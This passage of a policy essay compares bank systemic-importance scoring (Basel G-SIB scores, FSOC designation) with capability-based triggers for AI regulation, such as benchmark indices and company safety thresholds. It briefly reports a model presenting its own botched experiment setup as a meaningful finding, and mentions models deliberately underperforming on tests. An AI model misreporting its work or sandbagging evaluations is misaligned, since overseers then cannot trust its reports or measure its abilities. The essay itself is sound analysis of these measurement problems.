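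A more serious problem with relative scoring is that it misses growth across the whole industry. If every bank in the sample doubled its lending, derivatives and everything else, no score or surcharge would change, although the failure of any one of them might do far more damage than before. The cut-off and bucket boundaries do not correct for this, because the Basel Committee fixed them using data from the end of 2012. The scores always add up to about 10,000 (a little less because of the cap), so the average in a sample of 75 banks is about 133. The cut-off is close to this average, and most banks in the sample fall below the cut-off because a few very large banks hold so much of the total.

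One argument for scoring banks by their share of the total is that shares adjust automatically for inflation and ordinary economic growth, which push up every bank's figures. A fixed threshold in euros would catch more banks every year unless regulators kept raising it.

### The American second score

The United States uses both approaches. Under the current rule, described in the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a large American bank first calculates a "method 1" score, which closely follows Basel. It has the same five categories and the same cut-off of 130, but 12 indicators instead of Basel's 13. The missing indicator appears to be trading volume, which the Basel Committee added in its 2018 revision.

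A bank that reaches 130 under method 1 must then calculate a "method 2" score. Unlike method 1, method 2 multiplies the bank's figures for size, interconnectedness, complexity and cross-jurisdictional activity by fixed coefficients, so the score for these four categories doesn't depend on other banks' figures. If every bank doubled its business, that score would double for every bank. Method 2 also replaces substitutability with a measure of short-term wholesale funding, which is money borrowed for short periods, mainly from other financial firms and large investors. These lenders can withdraw their money within days, as they did in 2008.

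The bank must hold whichever surcharge is larger. Suppose it scores 320 under method 1, for a surcharge of 1.5 percent, and 560 under method 2. Method 2 adds half a percentage point for each band of 100 points, which gives 3 percent, so the bank must hold 3 percent. The choice of formula can therefore affect the surcharge as much as the bank's accounts do. *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026) reported in December that six American banks faced higher surcharges under US rules than under Basel.

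Fixed coefficients have the opposite weakness to shares, since scores rise with inflation and growth even if banks become no more dangerous relative to the economy. The Federal Reserve has proposed adjusting the coefficients for both, and was preparing to finalise the changes at the start of December, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

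The funding measure has a problem of its own. It is the only part of either method that uses a ratio:

Funding score = 350 × (weighted short-term funding ÷ risk-weighted assets)

A bank with $300 billion of weighted short-term funding and $1,500 billion of risk-weighted assets has a short-term funding score of 70. If its risk-weighted assets grow to $2,000 billion and its short-term funding stays the same, that score drops to 52.5, even though the bank is larger and probably riskier. Its scores for size and other categories may rise. The Federal Reserve now wants to count the amount of funding itself, and to set the coefficient so that funding makes up about 20 percent of method 2 scores overall.

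*Clash of titans* (Volkova, June 2026) reported that JP Morgan Chase and Bank of America had raised concerns about removing risk-weighted assets from the calculation, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley backed the change. The likely reason is that the first two banks have very large loan books, which hold their ratios down. If funding keeps a weight of about 20 percent overall, changing how it is measured mostly moves the burden from some banks to others. Any revision of a weighted score will tend to produce a similar dispute, because everyone can work out who gains.

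### Are equal weights justified?

The Basel standard gives each category a weight of 20 percent. These weights are not derived from data, and the standard does not estimate how much more damage a bank's failure would do for each extra point of complexity or cross-border business. Different weights can move a bank to another bucket. If substitutability counted for 30 percent and the other categories for 17.5 percent each, the invented bank above would score 260 instead of 226 and move up a bucket. If size counted for 40 percent and the others for 15 percent each, it would score about 215 and stay in its original bucket.

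The committee argues that the method covers many dimensions of systemic importance, is relatively simple, and is more robust than either the available models or approaches based on only a few indicators. There is also little evidence from which to estimate weights. Very large banks rarely fail, and governments usually step in when one is about to, so nobody observes the full damage. Equal weights at least make it harder to tilt the formula towards one kind of bank.

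Some categories influence the results more than others, even though all are weighted equally. Every category has the same average score, since the shares in each add up to 100 percent, but the spread around that average can differ widely. Where a few banks do most of the business, as in custody, they get very high scores and the category dominates their totals. Where many banks have similar shares, the category does little to separate one bank from another. The cap on substitutability addresses the worst case, but the same thing could happen on a smaller scale in any other category.

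A related complaint is that the score mostly measures size. Big banks tend to have more derivatives, more foreign business and more dealings with other financial firms, and the method counts the total amount of each. Size can therefore affect the score through all five categories, although its official weight is only 20 percent. If so, a regulator could get a similar ranking more simply by using total exposures alone.

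This goes too far, because the exceptions are the reason for having a score. A second invented bank could have the same 180 points for size as the first but lend mainly to households in its own country. It might score 90 for interconnectedness, 60 for substitutability, 40 for complexity and 30 for cross-jurisdictional activity. Its average would be 80, well below the cut-off, while the first bank's is 226. An asset threshold like the one in Dodd-Frank would treat the two alike. On the actual list, the FSB attributed the moves between buckets in 2025 largely to changes in the complexity of banks' activities. 第一财经 reports the same for 2026 and adds that size has become a weaker driver of scores in recent years.

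Dividing every indicator by the bank's size would remove most of the overlap, but a ratio can improve because its denominator has grown, as the American funding measure shows. Amounts are probably better for measuring how much harm a failure would do, even though using them counts size several times.

### The harm of failure and the chance of failure

The score measures how much harm a bank's failure would cause, not how likely the bank is to fail. The Basel Committee compares this approach to "loss given default", the lender's term for how much a loan would lose if the borrower stopped paying. Two banks with identical indicators get the same score even if one has twice the capital and far better managers. When supervisors override a score, they may not consider how risky the bank is or their opinion of how well its home country could handle its failure.

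The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do and leaves out how likely the bank is to fail, even though expected harm is the product of the two. This is because the surcharge is meant to make failure less likely at the banks where it would do the most damage. If one bank's collapse would do five times as much damage as another's, it should be about a fifth as likely, and requiring extra capital reduces the likelihood. Other rules, such as ordinary capital requirements and stress tests, deal with how risky each bank is. Including risk in the score would count it twice, and would let a bank argue for its removal from the list by pointing to excellent recent results, which banks also had in 2006, shortly before the financial crisis.

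Credit Suisse was in the lowest bucket of the November 2022 list, and the following March it had to be sold to its rival UBS in an emergency. The list would have been badly misleading as a ranking of how likely banks were to fail. But the bank's inclusion was reasonable on the committee's terms, because the Swiss government regarded its collapse as a threat to the financial system.

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in the same month is harder to reconcile with the method. The bank had about $209 billion in assets and was far too small to score near 130 points, but the US government guaranteed all its deposits because it feared that depositors would run from other banks. The danger came largely from similar weaknesses at other banks, such as large losses on bonds and many deposits above the insured limit. A score based on one bank's share of global activity cannot measure such shared weaknesses,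 however its components are weighted.

### Would market prices do better?

Economists have proposed measuring systemic importance from share prices. The two best-known measures are CoVaR, by Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier, and SRISK, by Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle.

CoVaR builds on value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for example on one day in a hundred. The analyst estimates the value at risk of the whole financial system given that a particular bank is in distress, and compares it with the estimate given that the bank is in its normal state. The bigger the difference, the more systemically important the bank appears.

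SRISK estimates how much capital a bank would lack after a severe fall in the stock market, often taken as 40 percent over six months. Suppose two banks have the same businesses and each owes €900 billion. Investors value the first bank's shares at €100 billion and the second's at €160 billion, and both would lose half their value in the crash. The first bank would be left with €50 billion of equity. If a sound bank needs equity of 8 percent of its debt and equity combined, the first needs €76 billion and is €26 billion short. The second would have €80 billion and need about €78 billion, so it has no shortfall. Their Basel scores could be almost identical, because the value of a bank's shares enters only one of the 13 indicators, the securities it has issued, where a higher share price slightly raises the score.

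SRISK therefore responds to weakness that the Basel score deliberately excludes. SRISK and CoVaR can also change daily, whereas the Basel list published in November 2026 uses figures from the end of 2025. This makes the two market measures attractive as warnings, but they are less attractive as a legal trigger. Some banks, such as the French cooperative group BPCE, have no traded shares from which to calculate them. Prices can also be calm just before a crisis, when a warning would be most useful. CoVaR measures how a bank and the system move together, which does not show that the bank causes the system's losses, because both may be reacting to the same recession.

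The most awkward problem with measures based on prices is that investors may expect a government to rescue the largest banks. The Basel Committee warns that such expectations weaken market discipline. They would also hold up a bank's share price, so a price-based measure could make a bank look safer because investors think it is too important to fail.

Comparing the rankings can show where the methods disagree, but it cannot easily show which is right. SRISK combines a bank's size with its fragility, and the Basel score leaves fragility out, so they often disagree simply because they measure different things. Market measures such as SRISK seem better suited to choosing which bank supervisors should look at this month, and the Basel score to choosing which banks should hold more capital for years at a time.

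### A score that outsiders can check

Anyone can reproduce the Basel score in a spreadsheet using published data. Banks with total exposures above €200 billion must publish all 13 indicators, normally within four months of the end of their financial year. The Basel Committee (2025) publishes the sample totals, each sampled bank's indicators, the cut-off and the bucket boundaries alongside the yearly list, and its online dashboard shows scores going back to 2014. The FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) links to the banks' own disclosures. If a bank moves up a bucket, the bank, its shareholders or a journalist can find the indicator responsible in a few minutes.

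Publishing the data makes it easier to argue the disputes above. A critic of equal weights can try other weights and see which banks change places. A bank that complains about exchange rates can show how much they affected its score. The committee also publishes the data so that banks and others can see how a bank's actions would affect its score and surcharge. A bank can use the same information to work out exactly how much it would have to shrink by the end of December to lower its surcharge.

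The 13 figures are totals, and the more detailed data behind them go to the committee's secretariat in confidence. Outsiders can check the division and the averaging, but they mostly have to trust the banks and their supervisors on whether a derivative or a Level 3 asset was counted correctly. Disclosure also burdens banks that are unlikely to reach the list. *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* (Walker, 2026) reported in October that raising the threshold to €350 billion could relieve 24 of them.

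Public data also put some pressure on supervisors. If they move a bank into a bucket that its score does not support, outsiders can see this and ask why.

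## Whether AI capability can be scored in the same way

A bank can take most of its 13 Basel figures from its accounts. AI developers know how much compute and money they used, but anyone who wants to measure a model's capability has to give it tasks and mark the results. A regulator who wanted a Basel-style score would therefore have to decide which tasks count. The main options for such a score are a general index that combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), tests of a single dangerous ability, and a comparison with the best models available at the time.

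### A general index

The research group Epoch AI maintains the best-known general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It addresses the problem that a percentage on one benchmark means little by itself. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 78 percent on a mock American school mathematics competition and 19 percent on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. To judge the model from these scores, we need to know how hard the tests are, and we usually learn that from how well capable models do on them.

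The index estimates both at once. Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes its formula from item response theory, a statistical method for comparing students who sat different exams:

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50 percent on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the expected score changes around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model must gain about 35 index points to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

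A computer looks for the values of capability, difficulty and slope that best fit all the results together. This works because the results overlap. If two models were tested on an easy benchmark and one of them was also tested on a hard one, that model's results connect the two benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number of benchmarks at 41.

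The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. When the index launched, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the "time horizon" that the evaluator METR measures. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in about half of its attempts.

Unlike a Basel score, the ECI is not a share of a total, so every model's score can rise at once. The ECI's weights also come from the data, whereas the Basel Committee gave its five categories equal weights. A benchmark counts more when it better separates strong models from weak ones, whether or not the ability it tests is dangerous. A test of how well models help with pathogens would count as much as a test of how well they solve crosswords if both separated models equally well.

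The index would also miss some of the models that worry lawmakers most. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own field. A single score can also hide differences between general models. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. A threshold of 165 would therefore cover only Astra if it applied to the overall score, and only Fable if it applied to the software engineering score.

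A model's score can change after its release. Epoch refits the whole index when new results arrive, which can shift a model's score even if its own results are the same. Fable 5.1 scored 164 in Lee's comparison. By 23 October its score was 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Whether a refit or further testing raised the score, the unchanged model would have crossed a threshold of 165.

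A model can also be too good to score. To keep out noise, the index includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark results fall between 10 and 90 percent, so a model that gets nearly everything right might not qualify until someone builds harder tests. A statute that relied on the index would need a rule for such models, presumably one that covers them.

Lawmakers would also have to decide who calculates the official score. Google DeepMind funded *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, and some of its researchers co-wrote it, although Epoch has full rights over the index. Anthropic runs its own version with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Banks, by contrast, all use the same formula and published totals.

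### Tests of one dangerous ability

Lawmakers are worried about particular harms, so a test of cyber or biological ability seems a closer fit. Executive Order 14409 already uses a classified cyber benchmark. A typical cyber test gives the model a piece of software and asks it to find a security flaw and write code that exploits it. Biological tests are harder to design. Testers can ask the model how to fix a failed laboratory procedure, but a good answer does not prove that a novice could carry it out. An uplift study measures the danger more directly by giving one group the model and another only ordinary resources, then comparing how well they do. Such a study is slow and expensive, and its participants have to work on a harmless substitute for a weapon.

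Epoch calculates a separate cyber score, which uses benchmarks that the general index leaves out. A model can get a cyber score even if it has too few results for a general score. This would help with specialised models, at least in cyber operations.

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get close to full marks. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cyber test. Saturation matters less for a trigger than for ranking models, because a model that scores 100 percent has still crossed a threshold of 80 percent. But if the dangerous level of capability is above what the hardest questions can measure, every strong model gets full marks and the regulator cannot tell which of them is dangerous.

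### Definitions relative to the frontier

A regulator could instead ask how far a model is behind the leaders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, does this to decide who can join. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of leading AI companies, defines frontier systems as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art.

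The best models gain about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If the best model scores 166, a threshold set one year behind it would be about 152, slightly above GPT-5's score, and would rise by more than a point a month.

The two definitions usually give similar results but differ if progress stalls. If the best model stays unbeaten for two years while three rivals catch up with it, the definition used by Brundage and colleagues counts all four as frontier models, whereas the Forum's excludes the three rivals because they match the leader without outperforming it. The Forum also compares a model only with others that are widely deployed, so a model kept for internal use does not raise the threshold.

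The length of the window can decide whether a law covers open-weight models, which anyone can download. Mantell and Stewart reported that the best of these scored about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. Such a model falls within a 12-month window but probably outside a six-month one.

A threshold that moves with the most advanced models makes sense for choosing members or for sending a limited number of auditors to the most advanced companies. It works less well for duties that concern a dangerous ability, because a model stops qualifying when its competitors improve, as happens under the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities. It also still requires a test to measure which model is ahead.

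### Why capability is harder to report than assets

Two accountants who apply the same rules to a bank should arrive at nearly the same total, but the scores from two teams testing the same AI model may not be as close. Those scores depend heavily on elicitation, the effort that testers make to bring out a model's full ability. Testers can write better prompts, allow several attempts, provide tools such as a debugger, or train the model further on similar tasks. A team that does none of this will usually get a lower score.

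Test-time compute, the computation a model uses while it works on an answer, also affects the result. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 percent at roughly 75 minutes. These scores are hard to interpret without the times. If a law set a threshold of 70 percent without fixing the time, tools and number of attempts, the tester could decide whether a model was covered by choosing those conditions.

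Scores can also be too high. Test questions leak into training data when people publish or discuss them online, and a model may then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. OpenAI built new cyber tests for Astra because old vulnerabilities might have affected the earlier results. Developers can also train a model for a particular benchmark. Epoch AI reports some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively, so the index may make their models look closer to the leaders than they are. Keeping the questions secret would reduce both problems, but outsiders could no longer check the score the way they can check a bank's.

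In October, Epoch's reviewers graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and found too little information to judge four more. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* argues that people often design AI tests without formal notions of validity (whether the test measures the intended ability), reliability (whether repeating it gives the same result) or calibration (whether a given score has a fixed meaning). If a developer challenged its score, a court would probably ask about all three properties.

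Epoch has also tested how well its index predicts useful work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from the group's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results against the standard they would expect from an employee. The top-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Some failures were basic. In one experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of runs could not return an answer, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing.

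In the next round, index scores and results on work tasks clearly diverged. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that no model met the employee standard. These two models were roughly tied at the top of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent on the work tasks and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Hong and colleagues had suggested that such gaps arise partly because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train for them.

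The October round had only 11 tasks, all from one employer, so a 17-point gap may be partly due to chance. Skill at research and graphics also has little to do with skill at cyberattacks. But the finding weakens the assumption that two models with the same index score are equally capable at any particular task. A legal threshold based on the index would depend on that assumption.

### Measurement error near the line

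Suppose a model's true score is 2 points below the threshold, and its measured score is normally distributed around the true score with a standard error of 3 points. The model will score above the threshold if the error is larger than +2 points, or two-thirds of a standard error, which happens about 25 percent of the time. By symmetry, a model whose true score is 2 points above the threshold will score below it equally often.

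Averaging four independent tests halves the standard error, to 1.5 points, and lowers the chance of a wrong result to about 9 percent. The table compares this with some other rules that a law might use.

| Rule | Chance of covering a model truly 2 points below the line | Chance of missing a model truly 2 points above it |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 25% | 25% |
| Average of four independent tests | 9% | 9% |
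| Highest of four independent tests | 69% | 0.4% |
| One test, with the cut-off set 3 points lower | 63% | 5% |
| Average of four tests that all understate ability by 3 points | Under 0.1% | 75% |

A statute that requires four tests but does not specify how to combine the results leaves the most important choice open. If crossing the threshold on any one test is enough, a harmless model just below the threshold on all four will probably be covered, because chance variation is likely to push one score over. If the law averages the scores, three ordinary results may offset an alarming one.

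Lowering the cut-off by 3 points makes it much less likely that a dangerous model is missed, but it also covers most of the models just below the old line. Any proxy involves this trade-off, but here the size of each error can at least be estimated.

The last row shows the most worrying case, in which all the tests share a mistake. Averaging reduces errors that differ from test to test, but not a shared one. If every team uses weak prompts, or the model deliberately underperforms, the average will be precise but too low. The chance of missing the dangerous model then rises from 63 percent with one test to 75 percent with four, because averaging leaves less random error that could offset the shared mistake. Partly shared errors also reduce the benefit of averaging. If the errors on the four tests have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a wrong result in the original example is 20 percent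 instead of 9.

Epoch AI publishes a 90 percent interval for each model's score. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.6, with an interval of 142.6 to 147.3, which suggests a standard error of about 1.4 points. This is smaller than the 3 points in the example, but it covers only the uncertainty in fitting the index to the reported results, not errors in those results from weak elicitation or leaked questions.

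### How companies word their own thresholds

Leading developers already use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls these the most common type of threshold in company safety frameworks. They are written descriptions of what a model can do, and no company decides whether a model has crossed one simply by comparing a published score with a numerical cutoff.

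OpenAI's framework has a Critical level for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines this as the level at which a suitably equipped model can find new security flaws and work out how to exploit them against "many well-protected systems", without a human directing every step. Most of the key terms are matters of degree, so an assessor has to decide how many systems are "many" and what counts as well protected.

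OpenAI reached its decision on Astra in two steps. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, given test results and expert assessments, the company could not rule out Critical capability. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded that the model met the threshold. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release with stronger protections. Even with full access to its own model, OpenAI took more than three weeks to get from the first finding to the second.

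Anthropic has had similar difficulty. One threshold in an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy allowed a model to keep the lower safeguards only if it was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In May 2025 the company applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold.

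These judgments mattered because the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. In February 2026, after using the policy for more than two years, Anthropic (2026) substantially rewrote it. The company had found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) includes detailed rules for risk reports and for outside experts to review them. Anthropic has kept revising the policy, and version 3.3 took effect in May.

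The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation measures. The company runs tests with a lower alert threshold, meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyber capability, but Google concluded that it had not reached the critical level. The alert threshold works like the lower cut-off in the table, except that crossing it leads to more assessment rather than directly to the full safeguards.

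The burden of proof strongly affects a developer's incentive to test well. Weak tests help the developer if duties begin only once someone has shown that a model crossed the capability threshold, but hurt it if duties begin unless someone can rule that out. Suppose ruling it out requires 95 percent confidence that the true score is below the threshold. With one test and a standard error of 3 points, the measured score must be about 5 points below the threshold. With four such independent tests, the average only has to be about 2.5 points below, so a developer with a safe model has a good reason to pay for more testing.

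This approach needs a stated level of confidence, because without one a cautious official could refuse to rule out almost anything. The approach also does not solve the problem of shared errors, since four weak tests can still produce false confidence.

### What experts thought in 2024

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts in autumn 2024 to say how far they agreed with 98 statements about thresholds. 166 experts took part, though not all answered every question. The survey was a joint project of researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD.

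The experts generally wanted several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, and did not want companies or governments to set them alone. They widely agreed that training compute by itself should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk, but disagreed about what compute thresholds should be used for. Some valued them as easy to measure and verify, while others thought they were easy to game and likely to go out of date. The experts also wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify, but recognised that the limits of current evaluations make this difficult for capability.

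The survey did not ask directly whether thresholds were appropriate, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that it may have implied they were. The replies also predate the models and most of the laws in force today. The replies are better evidence of what experts considered difficult than of which trigger a legislature should choose now.

The survey defined a capability threshold in terms of both a model's capabilities and adequate mitigations, and used the term "red lines" for capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the mitigations. If a law's coverage trigger took mitigations into account, a developer could argue that its safeguards were good enough to exempt it from the law that requires them. The Basel score avoids this circularity by leaving out how well a bank is managed. A capability trigger should probably also be based on tests of the model without its safeguards.

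### The case for and against a scored trigger

Supporters of a scored trigger can point out that a compute threshold misclassifies some models. As the Frontier Model Forum notes, better algorithms may allow developers to build high-risk systems with less compute, while some large models have only harmless abilities. A capability test can catch the high-risk systems and leave out the harmless models. Testing capability is also easier than estimating risk, because there is too little history of AI failures to calculate a figure like the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour that aviation regulators use. The Forum's members would benefit from thresholds they helped design, but these arguments do not depend on that.

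The errors may also be tolerable. At 14 points a year, an error of 3 points on the ECI equals about 11 weeks of frontier progress. A developer covered by the law because of such an error would often have soon released a model that met the threshold anyway. A numerical rule would also let developers see how close they are to the threshold, which companies subject to Executive Order 14409 can't do while the benchmark and threshold are classified.

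The main objection is that nobody knows which score corresponds to danger. For example, there is no evidence that a model becomes able to help with a biological weapon at 160 on the ECI, or at any other score. The Basel cut-off of 130 lacks similar evidence, but extra capital makes any large bank safer, so a slightly misplaced cut-off does little harm. A capability trigger is supposed to detect a particular ability, so a precise score is misleading if it has no known connection to that ability.

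Another weakness is timing, because nobody can test a model until most of its training is done. Epoch AI cannot run its own benchmarks on models that companies deploy only internally, so an outside index may have little data on the models that pose a risk before release. A law could require developers to provide access for testing, but it would then need another trigger, most obviously compute, to determine which models they must submit.

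The companies' own practice also counts against relying on a score alone. OpenAI had test results for Astra and still needed expert assessments before it could say that the model might have crossed the line. A regulator with less access could hardly do better with one number. But scores seem good enough to start an investigation. A high result on a cyber test could oblige the developer to allow closer testing, and the heavier duties would follow unless the assessors could rule out the dangerous ability. After a false alarm, the developer would then face some weeks of testing instead of years of compliance.

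## How much room regulators have to use judgment

If a high test score only starts an investigation, someone still has to decide whether the model is dangerous enough for the heavier duties. Financial regulators have had very different amounts of freedom in such decisions. An American bank with $250 billion in assets faces stricter rules automatically, and no official has to find that it is dangerous. Supervisors of global banks may depart from the Basel score, but only in exceptional cases and with documented reasons. FSOC has the most discretion because it has no score for financial companies other than banks, so its members must judge whether a company could threaten the financial system.

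### Overriding a bank's score

The Basel Committee calculates every score and assigns every bank to a bucket before anyone may propose a change. National supervisors can then propose moving a bank to another bucket or adding a bank that scores below 130. The change must materially affect the bank, for example by changing its capital requirement. Adjusting a score by a few points in the middle of a bucket would not meet this test. The committee makes a recommendation, and the FSB and national authorities make the final decision.

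Under the Basel Committee's standard, supervisors must support an override with evidence that others can verify. This evidence can include "ancillary indicators", which are figures that banks report but that do not enter the score, such as the number of countries a bank operates in. It can also include facts that are hard to quantify, such as a major restructuring. For example, if a bank takes over a large rival in January but its latest score uses figures from December, when the two were still separate, a supervisor would have good grounds for moving it up.

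A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger justification to lower the bank's capital requirement than to raise it, while supervisors from other countries need a stronger justification to raise it than to lower it. The committee explains this by saying that it sets minimum standards. The rule also guards against conflicts of interest, since a home supervisor may want to protect a favored domestic bank and a foreign supervisor may want to burden a competitor of its own banks.

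The committee does not seem to publish a regular count of overrides. When it set up the system in 2011, the scores produced 27 of the first 29 banks and home supervisors added the other two. In 2022 the committee agreed to use the same power to adjust the buckets of banks based in the European banking union, a group of countries with common bank supervision, according to a second set of scores. These scores treat much of a bank's business in other member countries as domestic. The power was meant for rare exceptions, but here the committee used it to apply a formula to a whole group of banks, in effect changing the rule for them without rewriting the main method.

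### FSOC's test for nonbanks

The Dodd-Frank Act allows FSOC to designate a nonbank if "material financial distress" at the company could threaten US financial stability. FSOC can also designate a healthy company if the nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness or mix of its activities could pose such a threat. An insurer that would have to sell billions of dollars of bonds quickly if it got into trouble might meet the first test. A profitable company that handles most of the trading in an important market might meet the second. Both tests use the word "could", so FSOC does not have to show that the harm is likely.

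Regulators' discretion has one firm numerical limit. FSOC's *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2012) explains that the Dodd-Frank Act covers only companies that get at least 85 percent of their revenue from financial activities, or have at least 85 percent of their assets in them. General Electric did not meet this test because of its large industrial business, but its subsidiary GE Capital did.

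FSOC must also consider ten factors, including the company's leverage (how much it has borrowed relative to its own capital), its relationships with other significant financial firms, its reliance on short-term funding, its importance as a lender, and how closely other regulators already supervise it. FSOC may add any other risk-related factor it considers appropriate. Like the EU's Annex XIII, the list gives no weights, and it has no cut-offs at all, so two councils could apply it to the same company and disagree.

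The voting rule is much stricter than the test. Designation requires the votes of two-thirds of the voting members then in office, including the Treasury Secretary, who chairs the council. When all ten voting seats are filled, seven votes are enough, but the Secretary can block a designation that the other nine members support. The members vote once on a proposed designation and again on the final one, and they cannot delegate either vote to staff.

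### The 2012 screen

FSOC's first procedure, which it adopted in 2012, had three stages. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Final Rule on Designation of Systemically Important Companies* (2012) describes how the first stage applied six thresholds to a broad group of companies. According to PwC, a company went no further unless it had at least $50 billion in total assets and met at least one of five other tests:

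- at least $30 billion of credit default swaps on the company, which are contracts that pay out if it defaults
- at least $3.5 billion of derivative liabilities
- at least $20 billion of debt outstanding
- total assets at least 15 times its equity
- short-term debt equal to at least 10 percent of its total assets

A company with $60 billion in assets and $22 billion of debt went on to the second stage, while one with $49 billion in assets normally did not, even if it had borrowed far more for its size.

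Cleary Gottlieb's *FSOC Poised to Begin Nonbank SIFI Designations Following Release of Final Rule* reports FSOC's estimate that fewer than 50 companies met the thresholds. In the second stage, FSOC studied these companies using public information and data that other regulators already held. In the third, it asked companies for information directly. Its analysis had six categories. Size, interconnectedness and substitutability covered how much damage a company's failure would do. The other three covered how vulnerable the company was to distress and how well existing regulators supervised it.

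Companies below the screen's thresholds had some reassurance but no guarantee, because FSOC kept the right to examine them anyway. FSOC also refused to exempt whole industries, although insurers and asset managers had argued that their businesses posed no threat to the financial system. Companies above the thresholds learned little about their chances of being designated, since FSOC eventually designated only four companies.

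In *FSOC Issues Staff Guidance Regarding Methodology Determinations for Stage 1 Thresholds*, the lawyer Steven Lofchie objected in particular to the threshold based on credit default swaps. He pointed out that swaps on a company are contracts between other firms, so a company could meet the threshold because of trades it had no part in. That is a fair criticism of swaps as a measure of what the company does, but they may still show how many others would lose or gain money if it defaulted, which matters for systemic importance. Lofchie's broader complaint was that the whole process remained "wholly discretionary" despite the numerical thresholds at the start.

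### Four versions of the guidance

The statutory test has stayed the same since 2010, but FSOC has twice replaced its guidance on how to apply it and has proposed to do so again. The proposal, published in March (Federal Register, 2026), would largely restore the 2019 version.

| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where FSOC starts | Numerical screen of companies | Risky activities across the market | Whichever tool suits the risk | Risky activities across the market |
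| Cost-benefit analysis before designation | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Separate assessment of how likely distress is | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| What counts as a "threat" | "Significant" damage to the economy | "Severe" damage to the economy | Events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy | "Severe" damage to the economy |

FSOC dropped the numerical screen in 2019 and has not brought it back. Under both the 2023 guidance and the proposal, the review of a company has a preliminary stage and an in-depth stage. FSOC itself picks the companies to review.

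The council unanimously adopted the 2019 guidance (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2020), and all ten voting members approved its replacement in November 2023 (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2023). The council then unanimously proposed reversing the 2023 changes (ICI, *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework*, 2026). The President appoints the voting members, and the presidency changed hands between these votes. A two-thirds rule can stop a narrow majority from acting, but it does little to prevent a policy change that every new appointee supports.

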